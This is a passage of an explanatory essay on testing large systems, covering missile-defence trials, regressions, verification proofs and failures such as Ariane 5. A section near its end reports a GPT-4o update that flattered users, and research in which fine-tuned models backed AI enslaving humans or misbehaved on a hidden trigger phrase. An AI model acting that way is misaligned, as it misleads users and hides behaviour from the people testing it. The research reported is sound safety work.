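Of the eight tests that failed because of Safeguard itself, seven succeeded on the second attempt. The trials were useful for finding faults in missiles and radars, but they could not show how Safeguard would cope with a large attack. The Meck installation had three computer processors instead of ten, six launch cells instead of roughly sixty, and no long-range warning radar. Because the trials would involve no nuclear explosions and few targets, the installation's software did not include the functions for planning a battle.

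Bell Laboratories therefore judged the system's capability mainly by simulation, and used the live trials to check the simulations. It also planned 37 tests in which the real computers at all the sites would respond to simulated attacks. About 12 would cover normal operation, and 25 would become steadily more severe, well into overload. In 1973, after an arms control agreement with the Soviet Union had reduced the value of the system, the government cut the programme to eight tests, none with more than the nominal amount of attacking traffic.

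Safeguard's response to overload went largely untested. Nobody could have staged the battle with real missiles. Engineers had designed a simulated version and could have run it, but the project ran short of time and money.

### Today's homeland defence and Golden Dome

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system that now protects the United States against long-range missiles, has also been tested against very few missiles at a time. Between 1999 and 2023, it destroyed its target in 12 of about 20 intercept tests. The tests did not all use the same interceptor under the same conditions, but even if they had, this record would be compatible with any hit rate from about 36 to 81 percent. In March 2019, the Missile Defense Agency fired two interceptors at a single target for the first time. The first hit the warhead, and the second hit a remaining piece.

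Tests against one missile are more informative for this system than they would have been for SDI, because this system is meant to stop a small attack, such as one from North Korea. Planners can also fire several interceptors at each warhead, which helps most if the interceptors fail independently.

Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump ordered work on in January 2025, brings back the larger problem because it is meant to defend against missiles from major powers as well as smaller ones. Like Brilliant Pebbles, it is to include orbiting interceptors that attack missiles during the boost phase. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, so the treaty no longer prevents trials of such weapons. Engineers could now fire more targets at once than they could in 1985, but after a trial with ten missiles they would still have to estimate what happens with several hundred.

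### How engineers validate a simulation

The Eastport Study Group thought simulation could "largely (but not completely) substitute for traditional testing" if SDIO carried it out with unprecedented care. The group distinguished *verification*, checking whether a simulation's program is correct and meets its specification, from *validation*, checking whether the simulation behaves like the real thing. A program can calculate the motion of decoys without error and still be useless if real decoys move differently.

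Safeguard is a good example of validation done well. For interceptor flights, *SAFEGUARD System Evaluation* describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Before a flight, engineers ran the simulation many times, randomly varying such things as radar noise, air density and the missile's performance. This gave them a range of likely results.
2. They flew the mission and recorded the guidance commands, the missile's acceleration and its path. Separate radars or cameras usually measured the distance by which it missed.
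3. They put the recorded conditions into the simulation and tried to reproduce the flight.
4. If they could not, they looked for the error in the model and corrected it.

Repeating each flight many times would have cost too much, so engineers chose a few flights that put unusual demands on the interceptor. They reproduced 17 Sprint missions and 10 Spartan missions in this way.

The Spartan flights show why the third and fourth steps matter. On five of the first six, the missile left the atmosphere significantly more slowly than the simulation had predicted. After engineers corrected their models of the first two stages, the simulation predicted results adequately. Without the flights, they would have kept trusting a simulation that was wrong about the missile's speed. Using flights to correct the simulation, which is similar to how the Navy uses Trident flights, justified some confidence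 in intercepts that nobody had flown.

Engineers could check their model of the Sprint missile against test flights, but they had no real mass nuclear attack to compare with their model of one. Their simulation of the whole battle combined simplified versions of the validated missile models with models of nuclear blackout and of how the computers responded to heavy traffic. The engineers could compare some of its results with those of the real computers running against simulated attacks. A disagreement would reveal a mistake in how the simulation represented the computers. But if both used the same wrong figures for how nuclear explosions block radar, the comparison would not reveal the error.

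Simulations are hardest to validate at full size or full load, where engineers need them most, because most of the real data comes from small, orderly trials.

### Testing the deployed equipment with simulated data

The panel also proposed *in-line testing*, in which engineers test equipment in its operating environment instead of on a test bench. They would send simulated sensor data to a deployed battle group, let its real computers choose targets and give orders, and simulate the effects of its weapons. They could repeat the exercise throughout the system's life, including after every change.

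This removes a serious weakness of ordinary simulation, because engineers no longer need a model of the computers, the software or the links between them. They can also create a heavy load without launching anything. If a program slows down when it tracks 10,000 objects, 10,000 simulated objects may be enough to reveal the problem. The faults in Cassandra and in AWS's lease program depended on the number of machines and on timing, not on anything unusual in the data, so a realistic exercise at full size could have exposed them.

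Safeguard had already used the method. Each site had a built-in "system exerciser" that simulated both the attack and the defence's own missiles. Engineers ran the same exercises many times and found that the overall level of defence was predictable, even though the sequence of events varied from run to run. Many results that first looked like faults turned out to be normal responses to rare events. This is some evidence that engineers can predict the overall result of a complicated simulated battle without predicting each step.

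Engineers discovered rather late that the exerciser could not accurately reproduce some important situations, such as the long-range radar seeing several objects close together as one. They had to modify it hurriedly, and blamed themselves for spending too little on checking it. The exerciser could also produce only a limited number of radar echoes, and one change to Safeguard's software restricted the radar's pulses to what the exerciser could answer. Testers who want to overload a defence need equipment that can also handle the heavier load.

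Even a perfect exerciser would bypass the sensors. It can send a computer simulated satellite data for 600 missiles, but it can't test whether the satellite would detect them through smoke, sunlight and the glare of nuclear explosions. The load on the computers could also be higher than in any exercise. If real decoys break into pieces that a sensor reports as separate objects, the computers may have to follow several times as many tracks.

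The panel wanted different teams to build several simulators, with independent groups to check them, so that one team's errors would show up as disagreements. This would help with programming mistakes but much less with errors about the enemy's plans, since teams that relied on the same intelligence about Soviet decoys would share any error in it. The panel also supported "red teams", groups paid to invent attacks that the designers had not considered. A red team can find a new tactic that defeats the simulated defence, and engineers can then correct the design. When the simulated defence wins, engineers still have to ask whether real sensors would have provided the data that the simulation supplied.

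## Changes that affect parts they were not meant to touch

A test result describes a system as it was when it was tested. Engineers then correct errors, add equipment and respond to new threats, so the system they rely on differs from the one they tested. A *regression* is a fault that a change introduces into something that worked before.

Once engineers change a part, it is no longer the part they tested. The Office of Technology Assessment explained this by comparing software with hardware. A technician can replace a worn component with an identical one and still use the original's failure record. A copy of a faulty program would fail under the same conditions, so programmers have to alter the program, and the old failure data do not apply to the altered version.

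A change can also invalidate tests of parts that nobody altered. Suppose a tracking program has always listed the nearest missiles first, although its specification doesn't require any particular order. A weapon program attacks the first missile on the list. Programmers then make the tracking program faster by removing the sorting. The tracking program still meets its specification and passes its tests, but the weapon program now fires at missiles that are out of range.

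Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they know how much behaviour has changed. Suppose the old version fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and the new version behaves differently from it in a fraction *d*. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so its failure rate is at most *p* + *d*. After 300 representative trials without a failure, engineers can put *p* below 1 percent. If they then run both versions on 3,000 simulated attacks and see no difference, they can put *d* below 0.1 percent, and the new failure rate below 1.1 percent. (Each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the total is at least 90 percent.)

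This works well for a change that should leave behaviour unchanged, such as moving a program to a faster computer. It helps much less with an upgrade that enables the software to recognise a new decoy. That upgrade is supposed to change the software's behaviour in every attack that includes the decoy, so *d* may be large.

### The Eastport panel wanted constant change

The Eastport Study Group expected a missile defence to evolve continuously in service, for longer than any earlier defence system. It called this "perhaps the most fundamental of all the system requirements" and recommended an "open system", built around fixed communication rules, so that engineers could quickly add unforeseen components and modify existing ones.

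The panel also wanted confidence from tests and saw "an obvious synergy between evolution and testing". It again cited the strategic offence, which the armed forces upgraded continuously and tested often. But the Navy can test a modified missile by firing it, whereas each upgrade to a missile defence would have invalidated some of the earlier evidence, which only more simulation could replace.

The panel recommended that every software delivery come with a test plan, and that engineers repeat the tests after any change to the software or its surroundings, even one they did not expect to matter. It also argued that an independent platform would keep the effects of an error local. Independence protects against a bad change to one vendor's platform, but not one sent to every platform at once.

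More frequent changes also require more testing. If each new version needs 300 representative trials, monthly updates require 3,600 trials a year. Parnas added that software becomes harder to build as the number of separately modifiable subsystems grows, and harder still when the interfaces between them change.

The armed forces now face the same conflict. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert describe how the US Navy updated the combat software of its Aegis ships at sea in 2024. They cite a Defense Science Board study that found a widening gap between how fast the Pentagon fields new systems and how fast it can test them. They point out that each update requires a check that a fix has not broken something else.

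### When repairs stop making progress

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, estimated that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another. A defect usually appears as a local failure, though its effects may extend through the whole system. The person repairing it usually did not write the program and often has little experience, and so tends to fix the visible failure and miss the distant effects.

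If each repair adds an average of *g* new defects, removing 100 original defects takes 100 repairs, then 100*g* more for the defects those added, and so on. The total is 100/(1 − *g*):

| New defects per repair | Repairs needed to clear 100 defects |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | The work never ends |

At Brooks's rates, maintenance is wasteful but still makes progress. László Belady and Meir Lehman, two researchers at IBM, found signs in data from 21 releases of OS/360 that maintenance becomes less effective as a system ages (*A model of large program development*, 1976). Programmers worked on roughly 14 percent of the system's modules in each early release. The fitted share for release number *R* was 0.14 + 0.0012*R*², which gives 26 percent at the tenth release and 62 percent at the twentieth.

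Programmers also touched a larger share of the system in releases where they worked faster. Belady and Lehman suspected that hurried teams were removing the symptoms of faults instead of their causes, and several people involved in the work agreed. Belady and Lehman proposed a general law that a program becomes more disordered as people change it, unless they work specifically to restore its structure.

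Their model of repair helps explain why. Some faults come from the original design, some from attempts to repair those faults, and some from attempts to repair the repairs. The number of possible histories doubles with each round of repair, even if the number of faults stays the same. A repairer who does not know a fault's history can easily undo an earlier correction.

Belady and Lehman admitted that their measure of complexity was inadequate. It counts planned improvements as well as repairs, so it shows how widely the work spread rather than how many regressions it caused. The curve must also flatten before about the 27th release, since it would otherwise pass 100 percent. Data from a second, smaller operating system and from an organisation outside IBM showed similar trends in growth and in the pace of work.

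The Office of Technology Assessment, drawing on an earlier paper by the same two researchers, warned of a critical point at which changes introduce more errors than they remove. It thought faster change probably brings this point sooner. Organisations respond by rewriting the program. The Navy, for example, had rewritten its Naval Tactical Data System at least five times since the early 1960s. A rewrite restores order to the program but discards most of the old one's test evidence and service record.

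Some programs can be changed with less harm. For each new uncrewed spacecraft, NASA adapted an earlier program that calculated which way the craft was pointing. Programmers kept the well-known calculations, altered the parts that dealt with new sensors, and produced 50,000 to 125,000 lines of code in about 18 months. The program had to be ready by launch and work when needed. Its developers had good reason to expect that it would, because they had successfully solved nearly the same problem many times, whereas nobody had solved the problem SDI posed.

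### The telephone outages of 1991

In the summer of 1991, a small repair cut off telephone service in several American cities. Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991) gives these figures:

| Date | Area | Customers affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Washington, Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia | 5 million | 8 hours |
| 26 June | Los Angeles | 3 million | 3 hours |
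| 1 July | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours |
| 1 July | San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes |
| 2 July | Pittsburgh | The same 1 million | 3 hours |

The total passes 12 million only if the Pittsburgh customers are counted twice. Early figures also varied. The Los Angeles Times report *Phone Service Disrupted by Overload* gave 6.7 million for the Washington region alone.

The affected companies all used Signaling System 7, a computer network that chooses a route for each call, with equipment from DSC Communications of Texas. DSC had field-tested a major update in June and found a fault in how the update created the routing database, which tells the network where to send calls. The company wrote a small patch to correct the fault, but a programmer typed a 6 instead of a D in one 23-character line. The software then sent wrong signals to the sites that transfer calls, and the network could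 no longer handle its traffic.

The field test exposed a real fault, but telephone companies then installed the update together with the patch, a combination DSC had not tested in the field. According to Andrews, in *Computer Maker Says Tiny Software Flaw Caused Phone Disruptions*, a DSC official told Congress that the company had not thoroughly tested its recent upgrades. The change probably looked safe because it was small. A Washington Post article reprinted in NSTA's *Computing Ethics* blamed three faulty instructions, out of several million, in minor changes meant to improve the equipment.

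DSC took nine days from the first outage to find the error. It sent about six engineers to each affected area, and 200 others searched at its headquarters. On 4 July a diagnostic feature narrowed the search to 200 lines of code, which engineers then read by eye. They identified the error the next day.

These outages hit separate companies on opposite sides of the country, whose networks did not depend on each other. The outages' common cause was a faulty patch that each company had installed, whereas the 1990 collapse of AT&T's network had spread from switch to switch. Federal investigators concluded that the companies could have avoided or at least limited the outages by telling each other about technical problems (Los Angeles Times, *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*). Pacific Bell could also stop installing the new network while it looked for the cause (Los Angeles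 Times, *Phone Outages Show Hazards of New Technology*).

### Hiding the decisions that are likely to change

Software engineers have a good way to address these problems, called *information hiding*, which Parnas developed. Designers identify the decisions most likely to change and hide each one in its own module. Other modules can use that module only through its *interface*, the list of operations it offers. Designers try to keep anything they expect to change out of the interface.

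*The Modular Structure of Complex Systems* describes how Parnas, Clements and Weiss used this method to rebuild the flight program of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. One sensor measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft. Different models of this sensor deliver data in different formats, at different times and with different amounts of noise. In the new design, one module handled these differences and gave the other modules only the angle. If the Navy fitted another sensor, programmers would rewrite that module without changing the navigation program. As long as the interfaces stayed the same, engineers should be able to run and test any mixture of old and new modules.

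This supports the Eastport panel's belief that engineers could add sensors and weapons without redesigning the whole defence. Safeguard offers some practical evidence that designing for change helps. While testing a prototype, its engineers found they had prepared the software for the wrong set of faults. Because they had built a general mechanism for handling faults, they could correct the mistake in a few weeks, even though this affected about a tenth of the program's lines.

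The method depends on predicting which changes will come. The A-7E team assumed the Navy would replace individual devices, or the computer alone, not everything at once. A missile defence would have had to handle changes that its enemy chose. The A-7E team also ended up with hundreds of modules and had to write a guide to help maintenance programmers find the right ones.

Some information could not be hidden. A module may conceal how a replaceable device works, but maintenance crews still need the device's fault reports. Any module that displays those reports may have to change when the device does. Parnas and colleagues called such interfaces "restricted" and limited their use.

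Parts can also affect each other in ways that an ordinary interface does not mention:

- **Timing:** A new version may give the right answer a few milliseconds later and make another program miss its deadline. The Space Shuttle's first launch attempt failed partly because of a lengthened delay.
- **Memory:** If one module takes more memory, others have less. This was a real danger on the A-7E, whose original program barely fitted into its computer and barely met its deadlines.
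- **Shared data:** Two modules may read the same stored height. If programmers start recording it from sea level instead of from the ground, a module that they forgot to update will misread a perfectly valid number.

Designers can remove some of these routes by giving each module a fixed share of memory and processor time. Formal contracts between parts can also state limits on timing. Information hiding makes regressions less likely and easier to find, but engineers still have to test for effects the design was supposed to prevent.

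### Testing again after every change

In *regression testing*, engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that the system can still do what it did before. Brooks wrote that in principle they should run every test after each correction. He said they must come close to this in practice, and that doing so is "very costly".

The cost depends on the kind of test. A computer can repeat thousands of small software tests overnight, but the Office of Technology Assessment put the cost of flight-testing the A-7's software at about $300,000. At that rate, twelve updates a year would have cost about $3.6 million. Engineers can save money by collecting many changes into one numbered version, as Brooks recommended, and testing them together. If a test fails, however, they have to work out which change or combination of changes caused the failure.

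They can also repeat only the tests that seem relevant, but they choose those tests by judging what the change could affect, and a regression in a distant part occurs because someone misjudged this. The Eastport panel's advice to test again regardless avoids the problem, but the work increases with every update.

Repeated tests provide less statistical evidence than fresh ones. Suppose engineers keep a set of 300 simulated attacks and correct each new version until it passes them all. Every version they release will then have a perfect score, however badly it handles other attacks. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, they need 300 new attacks that they didn't use to make corrections. The old set can still show that particular failures have not returned.

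### Systems that learn from data

Information hiding works because programmers choose which module contains each design decision. Machine learning leaves many of those choices to a training process, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on examples. In a large language model, the weights that help it write code also help it give medical advice.

Engineers at Google summed up this difficulty as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues, 2015). For example, a model that estimates house prices from floor area and number of rooms will rely more on floor area if it is retrained after the room counts become unreliable. The estimates then change for every house, although nobody altered the data on floor area.

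Sculley and colleagues also warned that improving one model can make a group of models worse. Suppose three models vote, and each makes independent errors on 10 percent of cases. The majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. Engineers then replace the third model with one that is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but always on cases that the first model also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong in 5.5 percent of cases, although a test of the new model alone would have shown an improvement.

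That paper was written when models were smaller and mostly made predictions. Ten years later, OpenAI reported a similar problem in a chatbot. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

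In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably added to the flattery.

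OpenAI had tested the combined model as well as the separate changes. The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Results for the separate changes had not predicted their joint effect, and none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured flattery, the behaviour that went wrong. OpenAI's explanation is provisional, since it did not publish a comparison of models trained with each combination of changes.

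### Narrow training with broad effects

Controlled experiments provide firmer evidence that training on one subject can change answers on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming examples. In each, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security weakness, without mentioning the weakness. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

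On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. Some recommended harmful acts, and others said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent, so the 20 percent figure partly reflects the choice of questions. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers.

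The researchers trained other copies of the model for comparison:

| Training examples | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user had not asked for | About 20 percent |
| The same insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose such as a security class | Almost none |
| Secure code | None |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Few |

The second row is the most informative because the assistant's code was identical and only the user's reason for wanting it differed. Training on insecure code therefore cannot explain the result by itself. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which the assistant harmed an unsuspecting user.

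In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. Without the phrase, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1 percent of the time, but with it, the rate on the selected questions was about 50 percent. The model would have passed ordinary regression tests unless the testers had included the phrase.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. In the original study, the smaller GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect, and an open model from Alibaba showed a much weaker one than GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues reported rates of up to 50 percent in the most affected model in their expanded account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. By then, other researchers had produced the effect in very small models by training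 them on bad medical advice instead of insecure code. A developer therefore cannot assume that a rate measured with one model, or one kind of training data, will hold for another.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why the effect spreads. They trained a model to give bad advice on one subject only, but to do so they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned a general form of misbehaviour, which fitted the examples more efficiently and was more stable than the narrow form.

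Developers have one large advantage over the designers of a missile defence because they can ask a model thousands of questions before and after fine-tuning, on every subject they can think of, at little expense. Such a broad regression test would have exposed the unintended changes in the model trained on insecure code, which a test of its programming alone would have missed.

Testing each set of training data separately may miss harmful data, because data with little effect by itself might have a larger one when mixed with other data. A developer could train one model on each of two sets, find nothing wrong with either model, and still get a compromised model by training on both sets together.

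## When proofs about parts or small versions cover the whole

Engineers who retest a system after every change still check only the cases they run. A mathematical proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of. If engineers could prove that a whole system works whenever its parts do, they would need to examine only the parts.

Proofs about parts can cover the whole when they concern a *compositional property*, which the whole is certain to have if each part has it and stated conditions hold. For example, if ten programs each use at most 50 megabytes of memory, together they use at most 500. Kills in a missile defence can't always be added this way, because two platforms may shoot at the same missile.

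### What each part assumes and guarantees

Few parts work properly in all surroundings, so engineers can specify a part by an *assumption* about its surroundings, including the other parts, and a *guarantee* that holds as long as the assumption does.

Suppose a weapon program guarantees to keep an interceptor on course, assuming that a new target position arrives at least every 20 milliseconds. A radar guarantees a position every 10 milliseconds, assuming that it tracks no more than 500 objects. The radar's guarantee is more than the weapon program needs, so together they will keep the interceptor on course when there are no more than 500 objects. The proof for the pair no longer depends on an assumption about how often positions arrive, but it still depends on the 500-object limit, and in missile defence the attacker controls whether that limit is exceeded.

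Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, stated the general rule, which they called the Composition Principle. A system gives its guarantee if:

- the guarantees of the parts add up to the guarantee of the whole;
- each part's assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees and from what engineers assume about the outside world;
- each part, taken alone, gives its guarantee whenever its assumption holds.

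Component tests address only the last condition. Engineers can check the other two by comparing specifications before anyone builds the parts. This check would have caught the problem with the weapon program that fired at the first missile on a list. The weapon program assumed the list was sorted, but the tracking program's specification did not require that.

### Two processes that wait for each other

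The reasoning becomes circular when two parts rely on each other's guarantees. Abadi and Lamport showed that the Composition Principle can then fail, even for two very simple programs. Process A sends a message to process B once it has received one from B, process B does the same for A, and neither does anything else.

Both processes keep the promise "I will never send a message, assuming that you never send one". The principle implies that neither will ever send a message, which is correct.

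The principle fails if "never" is replaced with "eventually". Each process is now required to send a message eventually if the other does. Both meet this requirement, so the principle implies that both will eventually send one. But each waits for the other, and nothing is ever sent. A tester who examined either process alone would give it a message, see the reply and pass it.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, explained the difference. A process can break a promise never to send a message only at a particular moment. The first process to send would therefore break its promise while the other was still silent, and so while its assumption still held. Neither program can do that, so neither process ever sends. Failing to send eventually is one of the "sins of omission", which happen at no particular moment, so the same argument cannot rule it out by showing that neither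 process could fail first.

A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* states that something good eventually does. "No platform fires at an American satellite" is a safety property. "Some platform fires at every missile within reach" is a liveness property, and the two platforms that each left a missile to the other violated it. Designers cannot settle for safety properties alone, because a system that does nothing, such as a missile defence that is switched off, satisfies all of them.

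Abadi and Lamport proved that the principle is valid if every assumption is a safety property, even when the guarantees include liveness. In practice, some part has to act without waiting. For example, if process A sends its first message unprompted, process B will answer, and both will eventually have sent a message.

Deadlines can have the same effect. "I will have sent a message by noon" is a safety property, because a process that has not sent one breaks it at noon. The 1995 version of the rule requires a guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption it depends on. Each process assumes that the other will send by noon, and silence cannot break that assumption before noon, so each has to send by noon even if it has heard nothing. A process that only waits for the other's message would therefore fail its own component test.

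Splitting a proof in this way requires someone to find the right assumption for every part. In a later paper, *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, Lamport argued that this is seldom worth the trouble. The main exception is a system that is too large for a checking program to handle all at once, but whose parts it can handle one at a time.

### Secrets that leak when secure parts are joined

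Some properties can hold for every part and still fail for the whole. Information-flow security, for example, requires that people who see only a system's public outputs learn nothing about its secret inputs. Daryl McCullough showed in *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988) that two parts can each meet a reasonable version of this requirement and violate it when joined. A simplified form of his example goes as follows:

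1. Programs A and B exchange secret messages over a link, and each sends them at random. B also receives secret messages from users.
2. At a public stop signal, each program announces whether it has handled an odd or an even number of secret messages, counting those it sent and those it received.
3. Someone who hears only B say "odd" learns nothing about the users. They may have sent one message while the link was silent, or none while one message crossed the link. A's announcement is equally uninformative.
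4. When A and B are joined, both count the same messages on the link. If one says "odd" and the other "even", the listener knows that users have sent at least one message.

No single run of B alone reveals the secret, because the same announcement could have had other causes. A's announcement rules out those other causes. John McLean pointed out in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed under Selective Interleaving Functions* (1994) that such a requirement concerns the whole set of possible runs. It is therefore neither a safety nor a liveness property, and Abadi and Lamport's principle does not cover it. McLean found that these requirements generally still hold when parts work side by side or pass information in one direction, but not when information can flow back.

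To solve this, McCullough defined a stricter requirement for each part, called restrictiveness, which still holds when the parts are joined. Designers who find that a property of the parts does not carry over to the whole can look for a stronger one that does, though they may have to reject parts that would have been acceptable alone.

### Proofs for any number of parts

The Eastport panel hoped to judge the whole defence from small tests. In mathematical terms, this depends on whether a property that holds for small systems also holds for every larger system of the same design.

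Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986) that no general procedure can decide whether a system behaves correctly at every size. Suppose the system of size *n* runs a given computer program for *n* steps and raises a flag if the program finishes. Running the system at one size shows whether the flag goes up at that size, but a flag that stays down through size 1,000 may go up at 1,001. The flag stays down at every size only if the program runs forever, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs.

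Apt and Kozen's result rules out a method that works for every design, but people can still prove things about particular designs, often by induction. Suppose processes arranged in a ring pass around a token, a signal that gives its holder permission to use some shared equipment. Exactly one process has the token at the start. Each time a process passes the token, it loses it and the next process gains it, so there is still exactly one holder. Two processes can therefore never use the equipment at once, however many processes are in the ring.

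For some designs a computer can settle every size by checking a few small ones. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved this for token rings in *Reasoning about Rings* (1995). The largest ring that needs checking depends on how many processes the property mentions:

| The property concerns | Largest ring to check |
|---|---|
| Each process by itself | 2 |
| Each process and its neighbour | 3 |
| Any two processes | 4 |
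| Any two neighbours and a third process | 5 |

The numbers make sense if we treat the unmentioned processes as filler. A process is affected only by the token leaving and later coming back, not by how many other processes the token passes through in between. One process can therefore stand in for each stretch of ring between the mentioned ones. Two mentioned processes that are not neighbours have two such stretches between them, one in each direction around the ring, which makes four processes in total.

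The theorem depends on strict conditions:

- All the processes run the same program, which has a finite number of states and does not use the size of the ring or its own position in it.
- The processes affect each other only by passing one token in a fixed direction, and the token carries no information.
- A process that has the token eventually passes it on.
- The property does not count steps or measure time.

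This is a precise version of what the panel hoped for, and here the hope is justified. An architecture can make it valid to generalize from four parts to a million by restricting the information parts can get about each other, much as the panel wished to do.

But a missile defence would have broken most of these conditions. Its battle groups would exchange tracks, and Ichiro Suzuki proved in 1988 that no general procedure exists even for rings of identical machines once they can pass richer messages. Its platforms would also move, fail and join other groups.

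The restriction on time may be the most serious. If each process keeps the token for a millisecond, a process in a ring of four waits 3 milliseconds for it to return, and one in a ring of 1,000 waits 999. "The token always returns" is therefore true at both sizes, but "the token returns within 10 milliseconds" is true only of the small ring. The faults in the Cassandra database that appeared only in large installations also depended on a time limit. In addition, each of Cassandra's computers kept records about all the others, so it could determine the size of the system.

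### Separate programs on one aircraft computer

Aircraft makers use *partitioning* to keep the parts of a computer system from affecting each other. Older airliners had a separate computer for each function. Newer ones save weight by running several programs on one computer, but without partitioning, a fault in a maintenance program could disturb the flight controls. John Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999) proposes the standard that faults should spread no further than they would if every program had its own computer and cables.

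The hardware separates programs in memory by checking every access against a table of what the running program may use and blocking any that the table doesn't allow. The operating system separates them in time by following a fixed timetable. It might repeat a 100-millisecond cycle, with 40 milliseconds for the flight controls, 30 for the displays, 10 for maintenance and 20 in reserve. If the display program gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own 30 milliseconds before the operating system stops it, and the flight controls still start on time.

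A partition holds even when a program ignores the interfaces that information hiding relies on programmers to respect. It also keeps evidence about the other programs valid when one program changes, because a new version of the display program cannot take memory or processor time from the flight controls. Regulators accept part of this reasoning. Under the industry guidance DO-297 (2005), suppliers can have the computer and each program approved separately, but someone must still test the programs together on the computer and then test the computer in the aircraft.

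Those tests are necessary because partitions block only some kinds of interaction. A program can send the wrong altitude on time and in the right format, and the receiving program may act on it. The tables and timetable may also contain mistakes. Delays also add up. If a measurement passes through programs on three computers whose cycles are not synchronised, and just misses its turn on each, it could wait almost 300 milliseconds in total even though every program kept to its timetable.

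Programs in different partitions also share the physical computer, so they all stop if its power supply fails. When programs run at the same time on different cores of a processor, they compete for access to memory, and one can slow another down without breaking any rule in the tables. Engineers have to run the real programs together and measure this interference, or limit it by design.

### The assumption that destroyed Ariane 5

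The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to a navigation unit whose design, particularly its software, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The unit calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 has a much higher horizontal speed early in flight than Ariane 4, so the value was too large. The unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. A backup unit running the same software had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

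The calculation had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for part of the flight so that the ground crew could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in its last seconds, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers preferred not to change software that worked.

They had also looked for this type of error and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, because they wanted to use no more than 80 percent of the computer's capacity and thought those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The software did meet a guarantee, but only on the assumption that the rocket would fly roughly like Ariane 4. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody could check the assumption against it.

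The supplier tested the navigation unit rigorously, but never with Ariane 5's flight path. Simulations of the complete flight used that path and many pieces of real equipment, but replaced both navigation units with simulated ones. The board concluded that a ground test of one real unit, mounted on a rotating table and fed artificial acceleration signals, would have exposed the fault.

A proof that the conversion could never fail would also have exposed it, at least to an attentive reader. The proof would have required a written limit on horizontal speed, which engineers could have compared with the planned flight. This is a strong argument for proofs about parts of a system, even when the whole is too complicated to prove. But the method works only for the code the proof covers, and only if someone compares the proof's assumptions with reality.

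### Bugs in systems with proofs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* examined how often such comparisons fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each had a computer-checked proof of correctness.

They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data, although these are notoriously hard to get right and the researchers had searched them specifically. The bugs were all where the proofs met something outside them:

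| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The "shim layer", which connects the verified program to the network and disks | 11 |
| The tools that run the proof checker | 3 |
| The specification | 2 |

The shim layer bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. Verdi's server was written to receive each client request in one piece, and crashed when a request arrived in two. Chapar was designed for a reliable network, but sent messages in a way that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data, so a user might see the reply to a question and then find the question missing. Three other bugs in Verdi crashed a server when another server in its group had fallen behind, which is more likely under heavy load.

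A more alarming bug in IronFleet's tools could make them report that any software had passed, even software that was obviously wrong, if the program that searches for proofs crashed. Another bug in the same package made that program crash.

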